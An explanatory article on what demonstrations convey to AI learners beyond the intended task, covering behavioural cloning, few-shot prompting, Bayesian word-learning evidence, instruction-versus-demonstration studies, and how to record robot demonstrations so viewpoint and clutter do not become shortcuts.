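# What Demonstrations Tell an AI System Beyond the Intended Task

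## What it means to give a task by example

People can give an AI system a task by describing it, demonstrating it, or doing both. A demonstration is a recorded or written example of the task being done. Robot engineers record arm movements, users of language models put worked examples into a prompt, and companies that build those models train them on sample conversations. Demonstrations suit tasks that people find easier to do than to explain. Their drawback is that they always give the learner more than the task itself, such as a recording's camera angle and speed or a written answer's length and author.

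Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to put a mug on a shelf by recording fifty demonstrations in which they steer the arm through the task. One camera to the left films every demonstration, the table stays the same, and the person works at a steady pace. The *LeRobot documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for its popular robot-learning toolkit, similarly recommends that beginners record at least fifty episodes for a first grasp-and-place task, ten for each object location, with fixed cameras and consistent grasping. Consistency makes the movement easier to learn, but it also means that the recordings show the task from only one camera position.

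### How examples reach a learner

The mug recordings would normally be used for imitation learning, training a system to act as a demonstrator acted. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the engineer pairs what the camera and the arm's sensors registered at each moment with what the person made the arm do next. Training then adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predicted movements match the recorded ones. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The policy copies the demonstrator's behaviour, but training doesn't require it to represent why the arm moved as it did.

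In few-shot prompting, a user places a few worked cases in a language model's prompt, such as three customer complaints with a good reply to each, and adds a fourth complaint for the model to answer. The model's weights don't change, and the effect ends with the prompt. Many researchers describe the model as inferring a task from the examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models this as inference over concepts that the model acquired in its original training and that the prompt evokes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a prompt is informative because it narrows down which task is at hand, and the range of tasks met in training limits what a few examples can convey.

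Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over to every later prompt. The basic procedure resembles behavioural cloning, except that the model learns to predict the next piece of text instead of the next movement. Both reward matching what the demonstrator did.

A method of reward inference would instead estimate the person's goal from the same fifty recordings, then plan its own movements to achieve it. If somebody lowers the shelf by a hand's breadth, a policy that copied the arm's movements may let go of the mug in mid-air, while a system with the right goal would reach lower. But the method could also infer the wrong goal, such as getting the mug to a spot that the left camera can see.

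### What the fifty recordings leave open

The camera position, the table and the pace are incidental features of the recordings, meaning that the person did not intend them as part of the task. Because the camera never moved, the shelf always filled the same patch at the upper right of the picture, and moving the gripper towards that patch was always the right action. That link is a spurious correlation, which holds in the demonstrations but not in general. A policy that relies on it has learned a shortcut, a rule that works only while the correlation lasts. This policy will stop putting mugs on the shelf correctly if somebody bumps the camera.

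The recordings therefore have task ambiguity, meaning that more than one task fits all the examples and instructions given. Researchers have measured this in both people and language models. All fifty recordings fit "put the mug on the shelf", but they also fit "carry the mug to the upper right of the picture" and "put the mug on the shelf, at this speed, when the camera is on the left". Another fifty recordings of the same kind would fit all three just as well. Telling the tasks apart requires a conflict test, a case in which the intended feature and an incidental one call for different actions, such as filming the same shelf from the right.

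### Inference from a suspicious coincidence

A learner can pick up on a constant feature of the examples in two ways, by inference or by fitting. A learner that considers how the examples were produced can infer that a feature they all share may be there because the task requires it.

Bayesian concept learning, a theory from cognitive science, puts this into a formula. Each candidate reading of the task is a hypothesis h, which covers some number of possible cases, |h|. The learner begins with a prior probability p(h) for each hypothesis and multiplies it by the likelihood p(X|h), the probability of seeing the examples X if h were the true task. If examples come at random and independently from the cases that h covers, each has probability 1/|h|, and n of them together have

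p(X|h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as h covers them all. If it misses even one, the likelihood is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the size principle: among hypotheses that fit, the smaller ones gain, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose the general reading of the mug task covers placements filmed from either side, while the left-camera reading covers only those filmed from the left, which are half as many. Five left-camera examples are then 2⁵ = 32 times as probable under the left-camera reading, because five in a row would be an odd coincidence if the camera could stand on either side. A learner that started with equal priors and considered nothing else would now give the general reading a probability of 1 in 33, or about 3%. That is also the probability it would give to a mug filmed from the right being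 part of the task, since only the general reading covers that case. A strong prior delays this shift but doesn't prevent it. If the learner initially considered the general reading a thousand times more plausible, it would come to favor the left-camera reading at the tenth example (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Fifty such examples would be about 10¹⁵ times as probable under the left-camera reading as under the general one.

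All of this depends on where the examples came from. If the learner assumes that the camera was merely the one at hand, the viewpoint has nothing to do with the task. Both readings then account for it equally well, and the ratio between them stays at 1 to 1 whether there are five examples or fifty. In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths (2016) distinguish strong sampling, where the learner assumes that examples come from the thing to be learned, from weak sampling, where the learner makes no such assumption. They apply this distinction to grammar. If a child never hears a certain construction, that is evidence that it is ungrammatical only under strong sampling. Likewise, the absence of right-camera recordings is evidence for the left-camera reading only under strong sampling.

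The formula also requires independent examples. The fifty recordings contain fifty separate samples of how the arm moved, but arguably only one of camera position, because the person placed the camera once. One sample gives a ratio of 2 to 1 at most, but a learner that counts every recording as a separate sample gets 10¹⁵ to 1 from the same data.

The prior is indispensable here as well. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner that gave equal priors to every logically possible set of cases would always end up preferring the set that contains only the observed examples, and so would never generalise.

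### The word-learning evidence

The experiments behind the formula tested how people learn nouns. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students photographs of objects with made-up names, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", and asked them to pick the other feps from 24 pictures. After one example, the students picked 76% of the objects in the same everyday category, such as other dogs for the Dalmatian. This figure and those below are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles. After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, they picked 16% of those objects, even though the extra Dalmatians fitted the meaning "dog" as well as the first one did. After three different breeds of dog, they picked 91%, and after three different kinds of animal, they also picked 87% of the more distant animals.

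Three- and four-year-olds behaved similarly in a version directly relevant to the counting problem. One group heard a new word three times for a single toy, and another heard it once for each of three similar toys. The children who saw one toy extended the word to 40% of the everyday-level matches, compared with 6% for those who saw three, so repeating one object did not have the same effect as showing separate ones.

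People also seem to care who chose the examples. In a related experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, learners generalised narrowly when a teacher picked three similar objects, and more broadly when the learners had picked two of the three themselves without knowing the word's meaning. The mug camera example raises a similar question, but the evidence here is thinner. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the comparison five times with adults. All five results were in the expected direction, but only two were statistically significant on their own. Pooled with the original data, the standardised effect size was 0.53, about a third of the 1.49 first found in adults.

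The results that fit the Bayesian account worst come from children. *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) repeated the toy experiment and asked parents which of the categories their children already knew. The narrowing appeared again across all 41 children, but it was just over a third as large as in the original. It came entirely from the children who knew fewer categories, whose everyday-level choices fell from 26% after one example to 0% after three. Children who knew more categories showed no narrowing. The Bayesian model predicts the reverse, because a child must know both "dog" and "Labrador" before three Labradors can look like a coincidence. The groups were small, but the pattern appeared again in a second experiment, in which the researchers put ribbons on the toys to make them easier to tell apart. Adjusting the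 strength of the model's preference for everyday categories did not reproduce the pattern.

Adults' narrowing is more robust, but it depends on the order of the trials. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran twelve experiments with 600 participants in total and found a large effect when the one-example trials came first. When the three-example trials came first, the effect disappeared or reversed, probably because participants still had the earlier examples in mind when they saw the single one. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the principle more directly and found support for it across diverse data. However, Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reproduces the narrowing with a model that builds a category step by step from the objects' features, without comparing hypotheses. Caplan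 also reanalysed earlier data and found that showing the examples together or one at a time changes how far people generalise, which a formula that only counts examples does not predict.

So people often narrow their reading after several similar examples, but it is unsettled whether they do it by anything like the calculation above. The size principle is safer as a standard than as a prediction of what learners will do. It gives the amount of narrowing that a set of examples would justify, under a stated assumption about how they were produced, and a given learner may narrow more or less than that.

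*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes as common the view that language models respond to prompts by Bayesian inference, and cites work that disagrees. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports an experiment with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained on several types of synthetic task. After three or four examples in the prompt, its predictions were about as good as those of an ideal predictor that knew the task type beforehand. Even if the Bayesian view is right, it doesn't establish which sampling assumption a model learned in training. In the mug example, that assumption determines whether the demonstrations favor one reading over another by 32 to 1 or not at all.

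### Fitting whatever predicts the action

In behavioural cloning, training compares the network's predicted movement with the recorded one and changes the weights to reduce the error. The policy can therefore learn to rely on anything in the image that predicts the movement, including the camera position, without inferring why the camera was there.

A camera that never moves can affect what the network learns, even though its position is the same in every frame and so predicts nothing by itself. While the camera stays still, the shelf's place in the picture corresponds to one place in the room, and the network can learn that correspondence without learning to recognise a shelf. The demonstrator's pace is part of the output that the network is trained to produce, so a network that fits the recorded movements well will also move at the demonstrator's speed.

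When two signals predict the movement equally well, the data don't show which one matters. Xu and Tenenbaum raise this problem against theories that children learn words by correlation alone. After a child sees three Dalmatians called "feps", dog features and Dalmatian features have both accompanied the word every time. A neural network in this position usually comes to rely on the signal that is easier to learn. A fixed patch of the picture is easier to learn than how to recognise a shelf from any side. As the network learns to use the patch, its error falls, and the error drives changes to the weights. Once the patch accounts for nearly every recorded movement, the remaining error is too small to do much to make the network learn the shelf itself. Robot policies trained on uniform recordings acquire shortcuts of this sort.

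The two routes call for different corrections. For an ideal Bayesian learner, one demonstration filmed from the right would rule out the left-camera reading, because that reading gives it a likelihood of zero. Xu and Tenenbaum treat a remark such as "it's a kind of dog" as eliminating every meaning that extends beyond dogs, and "the camera doesn't matter" could eliminate the left-camera reading in the same way. A network that fits movements is harder to correct. One right-camera recording among fifty-one supplies about 2% of the training examples, and the network may fit it as an exception. If the policy takes only images as input, it can't receive the remark, so the person would have to change the recordings.

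### What nobody wrote down

It would be a mistake, though, to aim for recordings that show only the stated task, because much of the value of showing lies in details missing from the instruction. The person who moved the mug also kept it upright, lifted it clear of the table instead of dragging it, and set it down gently. None of that was in the phrase "put the mug on the shelf", and the person might not have thought to mention it if asked for a full description. The learner picks it up anyway, in the same ways it picks up the camera angle. Sample replies to customers likewise show how courteous to be and when to apologise, which few people could set out as rules.

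In all fifty recordings, the mug is upright and the camera is on the left. A learner that ignored every constant feature would stop relying on the camera angle, but it would also stop keeping the mug upright and spill the coffee. Only the person giving the demonstrations knows which feature was intended. They can show this by varying the camera position while keeping the mug upright, or by telling the learner if it can take instructions.

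## Choosing between showing, telling and doing both

Instead of recording fifty demonstrations, the person with the mug could type "put the mug on the shelf". This requires a policy that takes instructions, such as a vision-language-action model, which is built on a pretrained image-and-text model and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction mentions the shelf but not the camera, so it counts against the left-camera reading. But it doesn't specify how to move the mug. *Just Like This* (2026) gives the similar example of "open the door", which fits many mechanisms and timings, while a demonstration can show the intended one.

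### What each form leaves open

A short instruction can cover more cases than anyone could demonstrate. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) observe that "translate French to English" covers every possible French phrase. But an instruction only works if the learner already connects its words with the right behaviour. Reynolds and McDonell recommend examples for tasks that need an unusual format or are awkward to describe.

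They also found that an example can make a model perform worse. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, a French phrase to translate with only the names of the two languages as a guide. It scored 33.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Adding one worked example lowered the score to 27.6, and ten examples brought it back to 33.4. The model had treated the content of the single example as relevant, as if the next phrase continued the same story.

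Examples can also fit more than one rule. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended answer was its maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America", because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. A word that is the same in two languages causes similar trouble. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) mentions the English and French word "menu", which fits both "translate this" and "copy this".

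More examples of this kind don't solve the problem. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts containing two, four or eight ambiguous examples with prompts whose examples pointed more clearly to one rule. The clearer examples consistently gave higher accuracy, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew.

### When people teach people

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared showing and telling directly in *Show or tell?*. Their first experiment put 416 people into pairs of teacher and learner. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth plus or minus one point, which only the teacher could see. After each round, some teachers sent chat messages, while others played the round again as the learner watched. In the simplest version, a single feature, such as colour, determined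 a shape's value. In the harder versions, the value depended on a combination of features, which one teacher described as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

At the end, the learners gave the value of each of the eight kinds of object. Those taught in words were more accurate, and their lead grew with the complexity of the rule. Going by the published regression coefficients, their odds of answering correctly were about 1.2 times those of the demonstration learners for the simplest rule and about 3.6 times for the most complex. Demonstration learners also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence for this was weaker. For example, someone who saw the teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that triangles were good and everything else was bad.

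In a second experiment, with 568 people, some of the teachers could not see the objects' colours, shapes or fills, only where the good objects were. This had little effect on teaching by demonstration but severely impaired teaching in words. Teachers resorted to messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which were of little use in the next round, when everything had moved. Even with the simplest rule, these pairs who used words scored lower than the pairs who used demonstrations.

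*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) found the same pattern in an earlier version of the game. When teachers could see what the learners saw, learners averaged 100 points with chat and 98 with demonstrations. When teachers couldn't see colours and shapes, demonstration learners averaged 105 but chat learners only 59, the same as people who played without a teacher. Words were more precise when they worked. Only chat learners whose teachers had the full view gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles, while demonstration learners were better at the broad rule that circles are good. The researchers suggest starting with demonstrations and then making specific corrections in words.

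For someone instructing a robot, the equivalent of the hidden colours is a word that the policy doesn't connect with anything in its camera image.

Demonstrations might have done better in these games if the teachers had tried harder to be informative. In the 2023 study's second experiment, 75% of demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus Doing* that people can adapt their behaviour when they mean to teach. Their participants moved across a grid with coloured tiles that the learner was unsure about. Those showing the task visited a wider variety of tiles than those just doing it, and revisited places an average of 1.4 times, compared with 0.1. Recordings of people doing their normal work therefore probably reveal less about what matters than recordings made for a learner.

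Words may also have worked better because people already share a language. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) tested this with pairs of neural networks that started with no language and developed their own code over 128,000 training games. Demonstrations worked better when objects came in three colours and three shapes, but the invented code worked better as the number of each rose to six. The comparison isn't quite even, because a teacher could send ten symbols but only two demonstrations. In an easier version of the game, though, sending more than two demonstrations had helped little. The result suggests that language has an advantage for complex rules even when teacher and learner don't start with a shared one, provided they have had the chance to develop it.

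### AmbiBench

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a benchmark that measures how well people and language models identify an ambiguous task. Each sentence has two features that could determine its label, X or Y. "The duck is in the canyon", for instance, mentions an animal and an outdoor location, but only one of them determines the label. The benchmark has six such features, in three pairs.

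To test the effect of instructions, the researchers gave people and models two labelled sentences, one from each class, and asked for the label of a third. The two examples weren't enough to tell which feature determined the label. An informative instruction named the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise", and an uninformative one did not. Each model received 720 prompts in each condition. With the informative instruction, people had perfect accuracy on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's two largest models trained with human feedback came close, and the other models did relatively poorly.

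When the name was withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing. The exception was a task about negation, on which people scored 100%. Perhaps people, unlike the models, strongly expected "may not" to be the point of the exercise.

Another test relied on examples, up to twenty labelled sentences, with the correct answer revealed after each guess. The researchers compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out all but one task and makes no mistakes afterwards. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of separating them. The probability that the task is still ambiguous after n examples is then

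(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

or about 6% after five examples and 0.2% after ten. The mug recordings never get there, because the camera stayed put.

The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, significantly outperformed the human participants, but both did much worse than the oracle. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling the model's performance superhuman, since the participants may have got tired or distracted while working through twenty sentences.

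They also showed that a model can learn to handle this kind of ambiguity. They fine-tuned an older model, trained without human feedback, on just 272 prompts in which two features competed. It then matched text-davinci-002 on pairs of features it hadn't seen in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied didn't improve performance, so familiarity with the format can't explain the gain.

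### How many examples a description is worth

The models in that study are long out of date. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested much newer models on a related problem, how to weigh a description against examples, and also compared them with a Bayesian ideal. Each prompt listed a few numbers scattered around a hidden mean, with a standard deviation of 60, and asked for the next number. Some prompts also described roughly where the mean lay. A description with a standard deviation of τ is as precise as 60²/τ² examples, which equals 4 examples when τ is 30 and 36 when τ is 10. The researchers measured how many extra examples a model would have needed to do as well without the description.

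For the more precise description, the ideal benefit was equivalent to 34.6 examples. With reasoning off, every model got less than a third of that benefit. With reasoning on, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as accurately as the ideal. Good current models can therefore combine a description with examples almost optimally, at least when the task comes down to one number and the prompt states how precise the description is. AmbiBench tests a different skill, picking out the relevant feature of a sentence.

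The theory behind the experiment helps to explain when to give both. Nguyen and colleagues consider tasks with d unknown quantities, where each example gives noisy information about a mixture of them. If the learner knows little beforehand, a reliable description that is as precise as c examples is worth about

c + d + 1

of them. With five unknowns and a c of 100, that is 106 examples. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to a different task. Without examples, its value then drops to 4.7, and making it more specific hardly helps. If the learner also has 100 examples, the same doubtful description is worth another 83.5, because the examples provide evidence of whether it applies. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 made full use of such evidence in the number task when the prompt stated the 10% risk, but again only with reasoning.

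Many instructions, like the one for the mug, are incomplete. In the same model, a description of three of the five unknowns is worth only 3.2 examples by itself, but 44 once the learner has 100 examples. At the start, nearly all the error comes from the two unknowns that the description omits. As examples reduce that error, knowing the other three precisely becomes more valuable. This is probably the best theoretical argument for giving both instructions and examples, because people can use the instruction for what they can state exactly and leave the rest to the examples.

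### Giving a robot both

Yu and Mooney (2023), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, gave a simulated robot arm both demonstrations and instructions. In each of 300 tasks, the arm had to put a particular object into a particular container, with three objects and two containers to choose from. Their system, DeL-TaCo, converts a recorded demonstration and a written instruction into numerical summaries and feeds both to one policy. They trained the policy by behavioural cloning on 198 of the tasks, then tested it on the other 102 with one demonstration and one instruction for each.

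The recording and the instruction each cleared up ambiguities in the other. If a recording shows a cup going into a red container at the front left, and the containers then move, the robot needs the instruction to tell whether to aim for the red one, the front one or the left one. When an instruction contained a description that was new to the policy, such as "trapezoidal", the recording showed which object was meant.

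Given both a demonstration and an instruction, the policy succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for the demonstration alone and 10.4% for the instruction alone. In an easier test, where training had covered all the objects but not all the colours and shapes, the figures were 26.3%, 17.0% and 15.8%. Yu and Mooney also found that, without the instruction, the policy needed fine-tuning on 50 further demonstrations per task, about 5,000 in total, to reach 20.0%.

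That is a large saving for one short sentence per task, but it may not carry over to other settings. A script generated the demonstrations, so the experiment didn't measure how much time people would save. The 50 extra demonstrations also added only about five percentage points, and a policy trained directly on the test tasks reached 47.9%. Whether an instruction or a demonstration works better alone seems to depend on the software that processes it. With CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, the instruction alone reached 13.7%, compared with 8.0% for the demonstration alone. Combining them was still best, but only narrowly, at 15.3%.

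### Whether both lead to the same task inside a model

A language model might represent a task internally in the same way whether the task is specified by an instruction or by a set of examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They worked mainly with Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on about fifty simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

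To find the attention heads that matter for a task, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer conveyed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact examples and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They did the same for instructions, using irrelevant text instead of shuffled examples. Adding up the average outputs of the twenty most effective heads gives a function vector, which can get a model to perform the task when the prompt doesn't specify it. Function vectors from instructions raised accuracy on such prompts from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

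Davidson and colleagues found that examples and instructions mostly do not produce a common representation of the task. The top twenty attention heads for examples and the top twenty for instructions had only seven in common in the smaller models and four in the larger ones. Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either alone, which supports the common practice of giving instructions and examples together. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger signal. The researchers note that they can't rule out that their method missed a common representation.

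The following year, Yang and colleagues found a candidate in heads whose output, when converted into words, describes the task, such as "opposite" for a task about antonyms. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for examples and instructions. Their contribution to performance ranged from 10% to 90% depending on the task, so they are only part of the mechanism. Examples and instructions apparently work through partly separate routes that share some of the task description. The missile example affected these heads too, activating those for "country" more strongly and those for "maker" more weakly.

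None of this lets a person confirm that a model has understood the task as intended. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) points out that finding task information inside a model doesn't show which parts of a concept the model recovered, or whether it also picked up irrelevant features.

### A procedure for choosing

The evidence supports giving both instructions and demonstrations for most new tasks, but one form is sometimes enough. Because writing an instruction usually takes less work than making demonstrations, it is reasonable to start with an instruction and add demonstrations where it isn't enough.

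1. Write the task down in a sentence or two, naming the features that matter and any obvious ones that don't. This is where words have the clearest advantage, especially if the rule combines several features. If the task is a physical skill or a matter of tone, write down what can be stated exactly and plan to demonstrate the rest.

2. Check whether the learner can use the instruction. If it takes only images, skip to step 5 and rely on demonstrations. If the learner does take instructions, try this one on a few cases where a misreading would change the result.

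3. If the results are right and the instruction was written for this task, use it alone. Examples would add effort and might introduce incidental features of their own.

4. Add examples if the results are wrong in detail, format or manner, or if the learner doesn't seem to know a word. Also add them if the instruction is old or comes from another task, since they give the learner a way to check it. They should be correct for the task as it is now, because an instruction and examples that contradict each other create a separate problem.

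5. Choose examples that separate the likely readings. For the mug, that means moving the shelf as well as the camera. For customer replies, it means including both short and long answers if length doesn't matter.

6. Correct any remaining errors in words if the learner can take them, one specific point at a time. With a language model, turn reasoning on if it has to weigh the instruction against the examples. If the same error keeps coming back, a further option is to train the model on the reasons behind the examples.

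## Recording robot demonstrations so that viewpoint and clutter do not predict the action

Suppose the person with the mug also wants the robot to put a bowl in the sink. They record the mug in the morning with the camera on the left, then move the camera to the right and record the bowl in the afternoon. The recordings now show two viewpoints instead of one, but the camera position predicts the task. A policy could reproduce every recorded movement by detecting the camera's position, without recognising a mug or a bowl.

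To keep viewpoint and clutter from predicting the action, the person recording demonstrations lists the features of the scene that could vary and tabulates which ones occur together. They then measure how strongly the incidental features depend on the intended ones, and record demonstrations that break that dependence.

### Listing the features

Robustness tests give a good idea of which features to list first. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language-action models that performed well on a set of simulated tasks, changing one feature of the scene at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the models completed and the average for all ten, calculated from the published figures. OpenVLA is an openly available model, OpenVLA-OFT is a variant of it, and the π0 models come from the company Physical Intelligence.

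| Model | No change | Camera | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| Average of all ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 60.9 |

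Moving the camera did the most damage. Changing the arm's starting pose was nearly as bad, averaging 30.5%, so it belongs on the list too, though it is easy to overlook.

The layout column combines two changes, adding extra objects and moving the target object. The extra objects made little difference to five of the ten models, including π0. Moving the target did much more harm, because policies tend to return to its old place. These results are only partly reassuring about clutter, because the extra objects were new to the scene. If a dish rack appears in every recording of the bowl and none of the mug, the policy can learn to use the rack as a cue.

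The second and third rows suggest an inexpensive precaution, which is to add a camera to the robot's wrist. With a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of tasks after the main camera moved, compared with 16.8% for the version without one. A wrist camera travels with the gripper, so its view doesn't depend on where the main camera is placed. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks.

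These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *AnyCamVLA* (2026) still calls sensitivity to camera position a critical barrier to using such models outside controlled settings.

### Tabulating and measuring dependence

The next step is to make a table of counts, with the intended features as rows and an incidental feature as columns. For the mug and the bowl, the table has 25 recordings under "mug, left camera" and 25 under "bowl, right camera". The other two cells are empty, which is a problem because the camera then predicts the object.

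Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, put a number on it. They write u for the factors that should determine the action, such as the target object, its position and the instruction, and v for those that shouldn't, such as viewpoint and background. A shortcut becomes available when u and v are not independent in the training data. The measure is normalised mutual information:

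2I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a factor, measured in bits. A factor with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. I(u,v) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one factor reveals about the other. It equals H(u) + H(v) − H(u,v), where H(u,v) is the entropy of the combinations. The result ranges from 0, when the factors are independent, to 1, when each fully determines the other.

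In the mug and bowl recordings, object and camera each have an entropy of 1 bit. Only two combinations occur, so their joint entropy is also 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and the measure is 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.0, the worst possible value.

Suppose the person adds a plate and films it from both sides, so that mug left, bowl right, plate left and plate right each make up a quarter of the recordings. The plate appears in half the recordings and the other objects in a quarter each, which gives the object an entropy of 1.5 bits. The camera position still has 1 bit, and the combinations have 2. The mutual information falls to 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5 bits, and the measure falls to 2 × 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.4.

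The measure depends on each object's share of the recordings. If the mug, the bowl and the plate each made up a third, the plate would appear less often from each side and the measure would be about 0.52. Filming the mug and the bowl equally often from both sides would bring it down to 0. That is the best solution if the person can still do it, but adding recordings of the plate is useful when the old recordings can't be changed.

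Xing and colleagues also derive a general result for two equally large subsets that have no values of u or v in common, such as a morning session and an afternoon session. If u and v are independent within each subset, the measure is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the subsets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). The derivation is short. Since the subsets share nothing, either factor reveals which subset a recording belongs to, and that is all it reveals about the other factor, so the mutual information is exactly 1 bit. The overall entropy of each factor is its average entropy within the subsets plus that same bit, so H(u) + H(v) is C/2 + 2. Dividing 2 by this gives the formula.

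For the mug and the bowl, C is 0 and the formula gives 1.0 again. If each session had its own four objects and its own four camera positions, in every combination, C would be 8 and the measure would be 0.33. Variety within a session weakens the link in this sense, but the mutual information is still 1 bit, and the measure falls only because the total entropy has grown. The camera position still identifies the session, though it no longer determines which of the four objects to pick up. The sessions have to overlap to remove that bit.

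A second result sets an upper limit on the measure when the subsets overlap, and the limit falls to 0 when they share all their values. But the proof holds only if the shared values are equally common in both subsets. Suppose 90% of the morning's recordings show the mug and 90% use the left camera, independently of each other, and the afternoon has the same proportions of bowls and right cameras. Every combination of object and camera occurs in both sessions, so the published limit is 0, but the actual value is 0.32. Including a few recordings with the other session's object or camera is therefore not enough to bring the measure to 0, and calculating it from the counts is safer than relying on the limit.

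The measure also misses features that never vary. If the camera never moves, its position has an entropy of 0 and shares no information with the action, so the measure is 0. The original fifty mug recordings would pass, although a policy trained on them may fail as soon as somebody bumps the tripod. Any feature with only one value in the table needs attention even though its measure is 0.

The measure also doesn't show whether a network will use an available link. Xing and colleagues argue that networks are most likely to use large visual differences. In a simple linear model, the first training step changes the weight on each factor in proportion to its covariance with the action. Putting two cameras t times as far apart makes the initial shift towards relying on viewpoint about t times as large. Real policies aren't linear, but the argument would help explain why robots sometimes act on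 the image and ignore the instruction.

The researchers found this structure in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings pooled from many laboratories. Each of the 27 sub-datasets they examined varied far less visually than the image collections used to train vision models. The sub-datasets also barely overlapped, with only 165 of 182,158 tasks appearing in more than one. When the researchers instructed three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

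In one of the sub-datasets, such links arose by accident because people moved around in the background during recording, and these changes coincided with changes of task. In the mug example, daylight could easily change along with the task too. The table should therefore have a column for the time of recording, and alternating between tasks is better than finishing one before starting the next.

### Recordings that break the link

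Xing and colleagues tested their theory on simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differed in where the bowl started and in the matching instruction. The training data had two halves, each with its own range of camera angles and its own set of bowl positions. The test swapped these pairings, so that a bowl position from one half appeared from a viewpoint in the other. The researchers measured success and also scored each attempt from video for shortcut behaviour, giving 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the viewpoint, 0.5 if it was ambiguous, and 0 otherwise.

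The experiments used three policies: Diffusion Policy, which takes only images; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and π0, which had already been trained on large robot datasets. Widening the range of viewpoints within each half, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three. With enough of either change, the policies, which had always failed on the swapped combinations, sometimes succeeded. Adding bowl positions helped the two policies that took instructions but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it had no words to indicate what mattered.

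The policy's reliance on the camera viewpoint fell before its success rate began to rise. A policy can therefore stop using this shortcut and still fail every test, because it hasn't yet learned the task well enough. Someone who looked only at success rates might wrongly conclude that varying the viewpoint had no effect.

More variety also made results worse in one case. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on new combinations dropped to zero. The measure reflects this, rising from 0.46 when two viewpoints have five tasks each to 1.0 when each task has its own viewpoint. A person who moves the camera every time they start a new task also ties each viewpoint to a single task.

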